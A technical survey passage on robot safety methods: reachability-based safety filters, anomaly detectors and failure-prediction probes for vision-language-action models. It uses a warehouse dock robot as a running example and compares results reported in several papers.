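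The team trained a remote-controlled race car this way on the physical track. The car made 60 decisions a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Averaged over five repetitions, the cost stayed within the budget throughout training, and the car ended with roughly twice the reward of the conservative policy. Wendl and colleagues also prove that every training episode satisfies the constraint with high probability, provided that the models' uncertainty estimates are reliable, the dynamics are smooth with well-behaved noise, and the conservative policy is safe. However, the constraint limits only the expected total cost of an episode. Keeping the robot out of particular states with high probability is a stricter aim, which they leave to future work.

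### Expected risk and the worst case

An expected risk can be low even when a collision is quite possible. Suppose the dock robot is 0.5 metres from a pallet and moving at 1.5 metres per second, in an aisle too narrow to steer around it. With the friction values used earlier, the robot needs 0.19 metres to stop on dry concrete and 0.76 metres on wet concrete. If there is a 5% chance that the floor is wet, an undiscounted critic scores braking at 0.05. It gives the same score to driving on for a tenth of a second, because the robot could still stop in time on a dry floor. Both scores are below a risk limit of 0.1, so the robot drives on.

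Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, asks instead whether any sequence of actions can avoid failure. An engineer first defines a margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive while the robot is safe and negative once it has failed. Here it can be the distance to the pallet in metres. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the safety Bellman equation as

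$$V(s)=\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as well as possible. The maximum selects the best action, and the minimum keeps the worst moment. Nothing is added up or averaged, so a long safe stretch can't make up for a crash at the end.

On the wet floor, the margin is 0.5 metres. Full braking is the robot's best option, but it would still take the robot 0.26 metres past the front of the pallet, so $V=-0.26$. The robot hasn't touched anything yet, but every available action now leads to a collision. On the dry floor, the same position has a value of +0.31. Nakamura and colleagues give an example in which the failure is harder to measure. If a robot arm yanks up the bottom of an open bag of sweets, there is a moment when no sweets have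 spilled but slowing down or turning the bag can no longer prevent a spill.

*A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the full theory, which handles uncertainty about whether the floor is wet by having an adversary pick the worst disturbances while the robot picks the best actions. If the engineer's list of possible disturbances includes a wet floor, the value is −0.26 however rarely the floor is wet, and the robot should have slowed down earlier. This brings back the drawback of assuming the worst floor everywhere, so the engineer has to decide which disturbances to list.

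### Learning a worst-case value

The classical method computes $V$ on a grid of states that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but the equation above is difficult to learn from. For a robot that stands still with a margin of 1, the true value is 1, but the equation reduces to $V=\min\{1,V\}$, which holds for any number up to 1. If the network's initial estimate is −5, the update leaves it there.

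The usual remedy adds a discount:

$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

For the motionless robot with $\gamma=0.9$, this becomes $V=0.1+0.9V$ (for values up to 1), and the only solution is 1. In general, each update shrinks the gap between any two candidate value functions. This property, called contraction, makes repeated exact updates converge to a single answer.

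However, the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the answer is slightly wrong. Suppose failure is certain, and the margin is 1 before it and −1 from then on. The discounted value $n$ steps before the failure is $1-2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the value is −0.06 at six steps and +0.04 at seven, so a robot seven steps from certain failure counts as safe. With $\gamma=0.99$, the value stays negative up to 68 steps ahead. Engineers therefore often raise the discount towards 1 during training. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different discounted update whose solution matches the Hamilton-Jacobi value exactly, and supports it with numerical experiments.

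Learning can also be slow, because each update carries information back by only one step. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead update from the worst margin over a randomly chosen stretch of many recorded steps. They tested this on a Unitree G1 humanoid that must keep its balance and avoid collisions, and report more accurate safety boundaries and margins than with one-step updates. The learned value describes one fixed walking policy, so it predicts whether that policy will fail, not whether a better one could still save the robot. On the physical robot, a headlight turns red when the value first predicts a violation, so observers can see how early the warning comes. The evaluation assumes that a run that ends safely would have stayed safe, which the paper acknowledges can bias the labels.

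### A filter that works from camera images

A distance in metres works as a safety margin for pallets, but there is no convenient formula for when a bag is about to spill. Nakamura and colleagues developed a latent safety filter that doesn't need one. It does the reachability calculation inside a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow the robot's actions.

First, an encoder network compresses each camera image into a short list of numbers called the latent state (544 numbers in one simulated task). A second network learns from recorded runs how the latent state changes after each action. The recordings should include successes, aimless movement and failures, because the network can't be expected to predict a spill if its training data contains none.

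People then label images as safe or failed, and a classifier learns to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative number for failed ones. This number replaces the margin $\ell$. The classifier detects only failures that are already visible, such as sweets on the table.

The safety value gives a warning in the moments before the spill. To learn it, the training software encodes a real image, tries actions in the world model and applies the discounted equation to the predicted states. The robot spills nothing during this stage because the actions are tried only in the model. In a driving simulation, the team limited each imagined run to 25 steps to keep the predictions from drifting too far from the data. The same training produces a safety policy, which picks the action with the best predicted value.

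While the robot is working, the filter encodes the current image and looks up its value. The robot follows the task policy if the value is positive and switches to the safety policy if it is negative. At the dock, the filter could let the robot carry an open crate at normal speed and override a sharp turn just before the contents started to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues report an F-measure of 0.984 for the monitor and 63.6% fewer safety failures than with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation. On a physical Franka arm, the filter let people move an open bag of sweets freely by remote control and corrected motions that would have spilled it. It also worked with bag colours and backgrounds that were not in the training data. They caution that even a perfectly computed value would give assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. *Uncertainty-aware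 Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) adds that a world model can wrongly predict harmless outcomes in unfamiliar situations, which makes the filter overestimate safety.

### Specifying a constraint with a photograph

The classifier fixes the definition of failure during training. A dock supervisor might want to change it for an afternoon to keep parcels out of a corner where someone is repairing the floor. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user change the definition by supplying an image of the unwanted outcome.

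The system encodes the image and measures how closely the robot's current latent state resembles it. Raw latent states work poorly for this comparison because two images can be similar in ways unrelated to safety. The system therefore uses another small network, the projector, trained on pairs of images with similarity scores based on where the objects are. In a driving simulation, the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states) was 0.942 with the projector and 0.755 without it. A filter with one fixed constraint reached 0.965, so the added flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly.

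During training, the software picks random images from the world model's data and treats each as the forbidden outcome. The safety value takes both the current state and the forbidden one as inputs, so a new forbidden image at run time requires no retraining. A threshold determines how close to the forbidden state is too close. Agrawal and colleagues set it by conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to keep the error rate below a chosen level, provided new cases resemble the held-out ones.

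On a physical Franka arm that swept chocolates across a table with a brush, the filter blocked movements towards whichever region the image showed. It also recognised a forbidden region halfway between two regions for which the team had trained separate fixed filters, and none of the fixed filters did. But the method assumes that the constraint image resembles something in the world model's training data, so the supervisor's photograph may not work if the robot has never recorded parcels in that corner.

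### How many safe actions a filter rejects

A filter that rejects every action never misses a hazard, so a low miss rate is easy to achieve if the filter doesn't have to be useful. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) held the miss rate roughly constant and measured how many safe actions different filters rejected.

The experiments used a simulated ball in a U-shaped maze with one block in a random position. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. Each filter was a classifier, which is simpler than a Hamilton-Jacobi value. It checked one short action at a time and braked the ball if it rejected the action. An action counted as a hazard if the ball touched a wall or the block during the action or the braking that followed.

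One study compared three encoders: one from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model trained with them, and a separate network trained only on the labels. It calibrated every filter to accept about 2% of hazards as safe.

They also grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and measured what they call the overlap, the share of safe actions whose cell also contained a hazard. If a cell holds nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject all ten to catch the hazard. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe actions that such a filter can reject while catching every hazard in the data.

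| | World model's encoder | World model trained with labels | Separate safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions rejected | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Reachable goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The trained classifiers rejected far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, because a classifier can make different decisions within a cell. The exact overlap also depends on the number of cells, but the separate encoder had the lowest overlap at every setting Mootz and colleagues tried. Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of its reachable goals, but it hit a wall in 37% of all runs and the block in 11%. With the separate encoder, these figures fell to 6% and 1%. The ball hit walls even less often with the other two filters, probably in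 part because they left it stranded in more than 60% of the runs with a reachable goal.

The row on block hazards is the most worrying. The filter on the ordinary world model met its 2% target overall but missed 15.3% of the hazards that the block caused. The conformal bound applies to the average over all hazards, so good performance on walls can hide poor performance on blocks.

To find out why, the team built 600 pairs of scenes with the same ball, goal and action, and moved only the block, so that the action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The ordinary world model's encoder gave the two scenes in each pair almost identical latent states. Its filter gave both scenes the same result in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter on the separate encoder distinguished the two scenes in 86% of the pairs.

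No safety filter can distinguish between two situations that the encoder maps to the same latent state. A filter is a function $r(z,u)$ of the latent state $z$ and the proposed action $u$, so it must return the same output whenever both are the same. Using a larger classifier or replacing the classifier with a Hamilton-Jacobi value wouldn't change this, since both take the same $z$. A separate encoder can recover details that the world model's encoder discarded, such as a wet sheen on concrete, but not details that the camera never recorded, such as a film of oil too thin to see.

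These results come from one simulated maze and one world model. The encoder can't account for every difference in the table. A classifier that received the block's exact position rejected 25.9% of safe actions, more than the classifier that used the separate encoder, so the rejection rate also depends on how well a small classifier learns to use its input.

### Which guarantees survive which errors

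A positive safety value guarantees that some sequence of actions avoids failure only if the failure labels, the encoder, the predicted dynamics and the learned value are all exact. Two weaker results need fewer assumptions. Exact discounted updates converge to a single value function for any classifier and world model, but if either is inaccurate, that function may solve the wrong problem. The conformal bound on missed hazards holds even if the networks are inaccurate, as long as new hazards resemble those used for calibration.

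| Source of error | Example at the dock | Convergence to one value | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure labels | Staff labelled collisions but not skids | Holds, for the wrong definition of failure | Holds for collisions only |
| Encoder | It discards the sheen on the concrete | Holds, with wet and dry floors merged | Holds on average, but the filter may miss most wet floors |
| Imagined dynamics | The world model predicts dry grip on a wet floor | Holds, for the imagined floor | Holds if the calibration hazards came from real runs |
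| Learned value | The network scores a doomed approach as safe | Doesn't cover the network's approximation | Holds if engineers calibrated this same score |

The last entry matters for AnySafe, in which Agrawal and colleagues calibrate the similarity measure and then apply the resulting threshold to the learned value, assuming that the value's errors are small. Their bound therefore covers recognizing a forbidden outcome but not predicting one.

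Earlier work that Mootz and colleagues describe shows how a guarantee about latent states could carry over to the real system. The filter would need one safety margin for errors in the predicted dynamics and another for the differences between situations that the encoder merges. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which the robot doesn't have. Their own bound also has a gap in practice, because they calibrated it on random actions and a planner may propose quite different ones. (Some filters adjust their thresholds to such errors as they run.)

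Rejecting a dangerous action helps only if the replacement is safe. In the maze, braking stopped the ball without any later contact in all 2,500 cases the team checked. At the dock, hard braking on wet concrete started the slide, so a filter could correctly reject driving on and still send the robot into the pallet by braking.

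## Anomaly detectors that flag the unfamiliar

Unlike learned safety filters, an anomaly detector needs no labelled examples of failure, because it scores how far an input lies from the training data. This protects a robot only if unfamiliar situations tend to be the dangerous ones, and each way of computing the score adds another assumption.

### Four scores

The simplest score is a distance. A network turns each camera frame into a list of features, and the detector measures how far the new list lies from the lists in the training data. Suppose the dock robot's detector uses two features, the roughness $r$ of the floor and the robot's speed $v$. In training, roughness averaged 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and speed averaged 1.4 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the two vary independently, the Mahalanobis distance, which counts deviations in standard deviations,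 is

$$d=\sqrt{\Big(\frac{r-2.0}{0.5}\Big)^2+\Big(\frac{v-1.4}{0.1}\Big)^2}$$

A distance score assumes that the features capture what makes a situation dangerous and that larger deviations are worse. When the robot approaches a newly laid carpet with a roughness of 5.0 at 1.4 metres per second, the distance is 6. The distance is only 1 when it takes a blind corner at 1.5 metres per second on ordinary concrete, as it often did in training. With a threshold of 3, the robot stops for the carpet and takes the corner at full speed. Yet Komarraju and colleagues measured the least slip on carpet, and a person could step out from behind the corner at any time.

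Reconstruction error is the difference between an image and the copy an autoencoder makes of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The error serves as an anomaly score on the assumption that a network trained on familiar images will copy unfamiliar ones badly. But the network may copy a new floor very well if the floor is plain, and it may do poorly on a familiar pallet in crinkled plastic wrap because the wrap has so much fine detail.

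A density score estimates how probable an input is, given the training data. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately simple one in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, for a camera system that finds the runway during landing. It measures an image's brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges, and flags the image if any of these would have been extreme in training. Fog could easily trigger it, but a vehicle parked on the runway would barely change the four numbers. More elaborate estimators use hundreds of features. All these methods assume that danger is rare in the data and that the estimate is accurate, which is hard to achieve with so many features.

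The last score is the disagreement among an ensemble of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks should give similar predictions where training data is plentiful, but their predictions can diverge elsewhere. This method assumes that the networks make different errors from one another. Random network distillation (RND) is a related method that needs less compute. It trains one network to copy the output of another, which has fixed random weights. The copy should be accurate on familiar inputs and poor on others.

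### Unfamiliar and dangerous

The carpet and the corner are two of the four possible combinations:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Dry concrete at normal speed: no alarm | A blind corner at full speed: missed threat |
| Unfamiliar | A new carpet: false alarm | A hose that would catch the wheels: useful alarm |

A better anomaly detector would not fix the two errors. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. It classified 93.7% of the original test photographs correctly, and 80.4% of the same photographs brightened by a factor of two. A detector that perfectly separated the two sets would reject all the brightened photographs, including the 80.4% that the network got right, and accept all the originals, including the 6.3% that it got wrong. The paper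 therefore recommends judging a monitor by how well it catches the network's errors.

They also point out that familiarity has no natural boundary. For example, brightness can rise gradually, with no particular value marking where the training data end. A condition can also appear in the training data without being acceptable. Dario and colleagues removed about 36% of the images in the runway training set because they lay outside the approach positions and angles intended for their system. A detector fitted to the whole set would have treated those approaches as familiar.

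Over time, false alarms can also train operators to disregard alerts, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. To avoid some false alarms, the detector in *RAFAIL* scores each relationship in the scene separately. It raises an alarm only if a relationship is unfamiliar and a network predicts that the relationship matters at the current stage of the task. This should help with harmless novelty, but an extra condition can only remove alarms, so it does not help with the blind corner.

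### FAIL-Detect and training on successes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, argue for training detectors only on successful runs. Failures are too varied to list in advance. One policy for putting a square nut on a peg sometimes dropped the nut early or late, left it tilted, or never picked it up. A classifier trained on some of these failures may not recognise the others. Collecting failures also takes robot time (one earlier project needed about 2,000 attempts), whereas a policy trained by imitation already comes with successful demonstrations.

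Their system, FAIL-Detect, computes a score at each step from recent observations, planned actions or both. The team compared nine scores, including RND, a distance to the nearest of 64 clusters of training features, and a new density score called logpZO. For logpZO, a network $f_\theta$ learns from successful runs how to turn an observation $O$ into random noise that follows a bell curve. The score is the squared length of the result:

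$$Z_O=O+f_\theta(O,0), \qquad \text{score}=\lVert Z_O\rVert^2$$

A familiar observation should give a result near the dense part of the bell curve. A high score means the result is far out in the tail.

Scores also rise and fall during a normal run, for instance when the gripper closes. FAIL-Detect therefore uses a threshold that changes over time, equal to the average score of successful runs at that moment plus a margin. It raises an alarm the first time a score exceeds the threshold. The team set the margin by conformal calibration, aiming for false alarms in at most 5% of successful runs.

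The simulated tasks included hanging a tool on a frame and passing a hammer between two arms. In some runs the team raised the camera by 10 centimetres partway through. On a physical station with two Franka arms, the robot either folded a towel twice or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The changes in the physical tests included a person pulling on the towel, a crumpled towel beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, and a green cleaning towel in place of the usual white or grey one.

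When the best score was picked for each setting, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robots, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy an engineer could expect, because the engineer has to choose a score before knowing which will do best. logpZO was the most consistent choice, coming first in over half of the simulated comparisons. It took about 0.04 seconds per step, fast enough to use while the arms were moving. Its alarms often coincided with something visible, such as the nut slipping out of the gripper.

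The physical tests also showed that harmless novelty easily triggers these detectors. With thresholds set from ordinary runs, most scores did worse when the starting conditions changed, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Xu and colleagues note that many of these successes were slow or jerky and suggest that they should perhaps count as failures. That may be reasonable for a towel-folding robot, but it changes the question from whether the task will fail to whether the run looks normal. They also tried calibrating on successful runs from the changed setting, but this helps only after someone has collected such runs, when the setting is no longer new. *PREFAIL* (2026) likewise criticizes detectors of this kind for tending to flag runs as failures too early.

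Later tests on VLA models gave mixed results. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) compared logpZO, RND and three distance-based scores on π0.5, and their balanced accuracy ranged from 0.54 to 0.70. In *ReAP*, logpZO scored 0.862 on π0, close to the 0.865 of the paper's own monitor, which was trained on both successes and failures. On OpenVLA, logpZO scored 0.531, compared with 0.770 for the paper's monitor.

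A detector trained only on successes gets no information about which deviations matter. It has never seen a spill, so it cannot learn that a tilting cup deserves more attention than a green towel. Xu and colleagues found that their learned scores sometimes depended more on simple signals, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images. Runs that succeeded by luck also teach the detector to treat what happened as normal. If the dock robot has taken the blind corner 300 times without meeting anyone, the corner is one of its most familiar places.

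### UNISafe puts uncertainty into the state

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy present UNISafe, which combines an anomaly score with a latent safety filter so the robot can steer away from situations that its world model cannot predict. They show why this is needed with a simulated car whose training data never included a drive into a forbidden rectangle. When the world model simulated such a drive, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

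UNISafe adds an ensemble of five small networks (ten for the car). Each predicts the next latent state from the current one and the proposed action, and expresses the prediction as a bell curve. The width of the curve represents randomness that would remain however much data the network had. UNISafe's uncertainty score $u$, the Jensen-Rényi divergence, measures how much the curves differ after allowing for that randomness. For two networks that each predict a single number with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and whose averages are $\Delta$ apart, it reduces to

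$$u=-\ln\frac{1+e^{-\Delta^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}$$

Suppose two networks predict stopping points 0.4 metres apart. If each prediction has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the score is 0.675, close to the maximum of 0.693 for two networks. If each has a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the score is 0.077, because the gap is small compared with the randomness that both networks predict.

The score then becomes part of the state over which UNISafe computes safety. The filter replaces the classifier's safety margin $\ell(z)$ with

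$$\tilde{\ell}(z,u)=\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the classifier recognises a failure or if the uncertainty is above the threshold. The rest of the reachability calculation stays the same, so the safety value also turns negative when every available action leads towards a known failure or an unpredictable situation. If even the backup action is too uncertain, the robot halts.

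In one test, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle, and its data consisted of 1,000 safe expert runs and 50 random ones. UNISafe's safety value had a balanced accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for the same filter without the uncertainty score. When the car started facing the obstacle, UNISafe kept it safe in 82% of cases, compared with 63% for the other filter. With 500 random runs in the data, both filters reached a balanced accuracy of 0.97. The uncertainty score is therefore most useful when the data contain few failures.

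A harder simulation had a robot arm pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. These are the results from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Trained on successful runs only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe with plain ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% |

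Plain variance, which doesn't separate disagreement from expected randomness, prevented slightly more failures than UNISafe but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished, so the separation mostly reduces needless interventions. UNISafe also did better than the filter trained only on successes, which suggests that examples of failure help, although that filter had only half as many training runs.

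A physical Franka arm had to take a block from a Jenga tower and put it on top. The team replayed 50 sequences of commands that had previously toppled the tower. With UNISafe, 8% of the replays ended in failure, compared with 82% for the filter without the uncertainty score. Every sequence needed an intervention, so the replays don't measure how often UNISafe would interrupt safe play. In a separate demonstration, the team changed the colour of the target block, and the ensemble's uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the filter kept working. Larger visual changes made the robot halt.

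### When the whole ensemble is wrong

UNISafe treats the world model's uncertainty as a stand-in for danger that the training data don't show. This can make it too cautious. In the car experiments, driving off the edge of the map was safe but unfamiliar, so the filter would have penalised the car for escaping the obstacle that way. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there, but a warehouse robot has no list of places that are unfamiliar but safe.

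Confident errors are more dangerous. Suppose network $k$ predicts the true value plus an error $b$ that all the networks share and an error $e_k$ of its own. Subtracting one network's prediction from another's cancels $b$, so the shared error doesn't affect their disagreement, however large it is. If a thin film of oil covers the dock, five networks trained on dry concrete might predict stopping distances of 0.18, 0.19, 0.19, 0.19 and 0.20 metres. The standard deviation is less than a centimetre, but the robot needs 0.76 metres to stop if the oil is as slippery as the wet floor described earlier.

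UNISafe's networks are likely to share errors because they all train on the same runs and receive latent states from the same frozen world model. If that model's encoder discards the position of a block, as the one Mootz and colleagues tested did, every network loses the same information. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy acknowledge that predictions for familiar transitions can still be wrong and that a separate ensemble may not capture the world model's true uncertainty. They tried an ensemble of the world model's own transition networks, but its balanced accuracy in the car task was lower (0.911 against 0.941).

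The UNISafe experiments don't measure how often the ensemble is confidently wrong. In the block task, one run in five still failed with UNISafe. Some of those failures may have come from errors shared across the ensemble, and others from an inaccurate safety value or a backup action that didn't work. Separating these causes would require recording the uncertainty before each failure and counting the failures that it never flagged.

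Consistency over time has the same weakness as agreement between networks. One of the scores Xu and colleagues tested measures how much a policy's successive action plans conflict. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that a policy can also fail while acting consistently, by making no progress on its task, and adds a detector that checks for progress over a longer period.

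Adding more networks of the same kind would not remove a shared error. Training them on different runs or giving them different sensors might help, because they might then make different mistakes. The dock robot could also brake lightly as it enters the dock and compare the slip it measures with the slip the networks predicted. This check could expose an error common to all five networks, but only once the wheels are on the oil.

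## Failure monitors inside robot foundation models

A monitor that is also trained on failed runs can learn which deviations lead to failure. If the robot runs a VLA model, the monitor can use the model's internal activations as input instead of the camera image.

A VLA model passes the camera images and the instruction through a stack of layers. Each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations, and the final layers turn them into a short batch of motor commands. A probe is a small network that reads the activations at one layer and outputs a threat score, leaving the VLA model unchanged. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe called VLA-TuG. It averages the activations separately for two camera views and the instruction, which gives 6,144 numbers per decision.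 A recurrent network reads these numbers one decision after another, so the score reflects the whole run so far. In one simulated benchmark, each decision covers 400 milliseconds of movement, and the probe adds 0.12 milliseconds of computing time.

The model's activations may reveal a failure early because the model computes them before the arm moves. Suppose a warehouse arm is told to pick up a blue parcel, but its model has selected the grey one beside it. The first half-second of reaching may look the same for either parcel, while the activations already differ. The activations also combine the image with the instruction, and a detector that receives only the image can't identify the correct parcel.

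Predicting a failure from a model's activations does not show that the activations cause it. If the dock robot slips more on rainy mornings and its activations differ in grey light, a probe can predict slips from the light. *SAFE* describes a simpler shortcut. One simulator stops a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed time would look perfect. The team therefore compared all runs of a task at the length of the shortest one. To establish a cause, an experimenter would have to alter the activations and see whether the failure rate changed, which the experiments below don't do. A monitor can work without a causal signal, but one that relies on the light stops working when the light changes and the floor is just as slippery as before.

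### SAFE and its whole-run labels

SAFE is the usual starting point for these monitors, and later papers use it as the method to beat. Its probe reads activations from the VLA model's last layer, just before the model converts them into actions. People label each recorded run as a success or a failure, and training applies that one label to every moment of the run. One version uses a recurrent network. The other scores each moment separately and adds up the results:

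$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the list of activations at step $\tau$, $g$ is a small network, and $\sigma$ maps the network's output to between 0 and 1. This total can only rise, even in a successful run, so the alarm threshold has to change over time. The team sets the threshold by conformal calibration on successful runs.

VLA models are often given new tasks, so the team trained one probe on several tasks and tested it on others. Averaged over four simulated combinations of model and benchmark, the summing version had an AUROC of 0.81 on familiar tasks and 0.78 on unseen ones. The best competing method on unseen tasks, which compared new activations with stored ones from successes and failures, scored 0.81 and 0.74.

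The results on a real Franka arm were much weaker. The team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and held out three tasks at a time. The AUROC fell from 0.87 on familiar tasks to 0.64 on unseen ones (random guessing gives 0.5). When the team plotted activations from one model run in simulation, failed runs from different tasks gathered in the same region, and one run entered it when the robot dropped a pot. In a plot for the real arm, failed runs did not separate from successful ones, perhaps because the tasks and failures were more varied.

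For one model tested in simulation, SAFE flagged 40% of the failures after only one time step. The robot had barely moved by then, so the probe was probably responding to a difficult task or starting layout rather than to a mistake. Such an early alarm gives an operator plenty of lead time, but the operator can't use it to decide when to step in.

### Which moments to label dangerous

Whole-run labels mix evidence from before a failure with evidence from after it. If an arm drops a parcel 20 seconds into a 30-second run, the last ten seconds show an empty gripper and a parcel on the floor. A probe can easily learn to recognise that scene, but the warning would come too late to be useful. Podolinsky and colleagues therefore compared four ways of labelling failed runs, and always labelled successful runs safe.

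They also used a stricter measure than AUROC. An alarm counts only if it comes at or before the moment of failure, and the score averages the share of failures caught this way over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40%. A perfect monitor scores 100, and one that flags random runs as soon as they start scores 20.

| Scheme | More than 2.4 s before failure | Last 2.4 s before failure | After failure | Score on new tasks | Score on new skills |
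|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-onset | Dangerous | Dangerous | Left out | 40.2 | 39.0 |
| Onset | Safe | Dangerous | Left out | 39.9 | 25.5 |
| Whole run | Dangerous | Dangerous | Dangerous | 38.4 | 21.6 |
| Post-onset | Safe | Dangerous | Dangerous | 31.3 | 17.0 |

The scores are for tasks missing from the training data. "New tasks" can still use familiar skills, while "new skills" leaves out a whole type of behaviour, such as stacking. The scheme that labels the early part of a run safe but includes everything after the failure did worst, possibly because the probe may have learned to recognise the aftermath of a failure. On a smaller benchmark the schemes differed only slightly. With one VLA model, whole-run labels scored a little higher on unseen tasks, but the difference was well within the spread between repetitions.

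Oddly, the pre-onset scheme labels good movements as dangerous if the run later fails. It may work because signs of failure appear more than 2.4 seconds ahead, but it may also train the probe to recognise hard tasks from the start. Both would raise the early-detection score.

### How well VLA-TuG predicts

Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 3,180 simulated episodes of two VLA models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T-N1.7, and 1,537 of the episodes failed. Each model ran 500 episodes of LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks, with objects partly blocking the camera in half of the episodes. GR00T also ran 2,180 episodes on 218 tasks from a larger benchmark, LIBERO-X. Google's Gemini model labelled the type and moment of each failure from the videos, for less than $50 in total. The researchers also recorded 399 runs of GR00T controlling a real Kinova arm on eight tabletop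 tasks, and 254 of them failed.

These are the early-detection scores:

| Test | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, unseen tasks | SAFE (recurrent), unseen | SAFE (summing), unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10, π0.5 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 34.9 | 39.9 |
| LIBERO-10, GR00T | 70.5 | 47.4 | 51.2 | 39.2 |
| LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.3 |
| LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 41.2 | 46.2 |
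| LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 30.1 | 23.5 |
| Real arm | 47.6 | 25.8 | 25.1 | 20.2 |

The improvement of up to 30% that the paper reports is a relative gain on new skills, where VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and recurrent SAFE scored 30.1. This is a real advantage in the hardest simulated test, but on new combinations VLA-TuG leads the summing version of SAFE by less than one point. VLA-TuG also scored at least 20 points lower on unseen tasks than on familiar ones in every test, and both versions of SAFE did worse on unseen tasks too. A simple Mahalanobis distance often matched or beat the learned probes on familiar tasks, reaching 85.7 with π0.5, but it scored lower than VLA-TuG on unseen tasks in all six tests.

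On the real arm, VLA-TuG scored 25.8, barely above the 20 expected from random flagging. Its lead over SAFE on the arm also depends on the exact timing of the failure labels. When Podolinsky and colleagues moved every labelled failure one second later, recurrent SAFE scored higher, but the ranking on LIBERO-X didn't change.

An alarm at the exact moment of failure also counts as early, so these scores don't show how often a robot would have time to react. For a dock robot that needs a second to brake, the score should include only alarms that come at least a second before the harm.

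### A joint limit on misses and false alarms

SAFE's conformal threshold limits false alarms but does not limit misses. VLA-TuG uses a procedure called Learn-then-Test to limit both. The software tries 181 thresholds on held-out runs. For each, it counts the successful runs with an alarm and the failed runs without an early alarm. It then calculates how likely such low counts would be if the true rate of either error exceeded its limit, and accepts the threshold only if this probability is very small. With at least 90% probability, every accepted threshold meets both limits on new runs that resemble the held-out ones. If no threshold passes, the software returns none, which warns the engineer before deployment.

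The team trained 14 monitors on different splits of LIBERO-X. On familiar tasks, both limits held for every monitor that received a threshold. The formal guarantee doesn't extend to unseen tasks, where the results were as follows:

| Most false alarms allowed | Least early detection allowed | Monitors given a threshold | False-alarm limit held | Early-detection limit held | False-alarm limit held with two conformal methods |
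|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 2 and 4 of 14 |
| 20% | 35% | 7 of 14 | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 3 and 3 of 14 |
| 25% | 35% | 8 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 1 and 1 of 14 |
| 30% | 45% | 7 of 14 | 6 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 0 and 1 of 14 |
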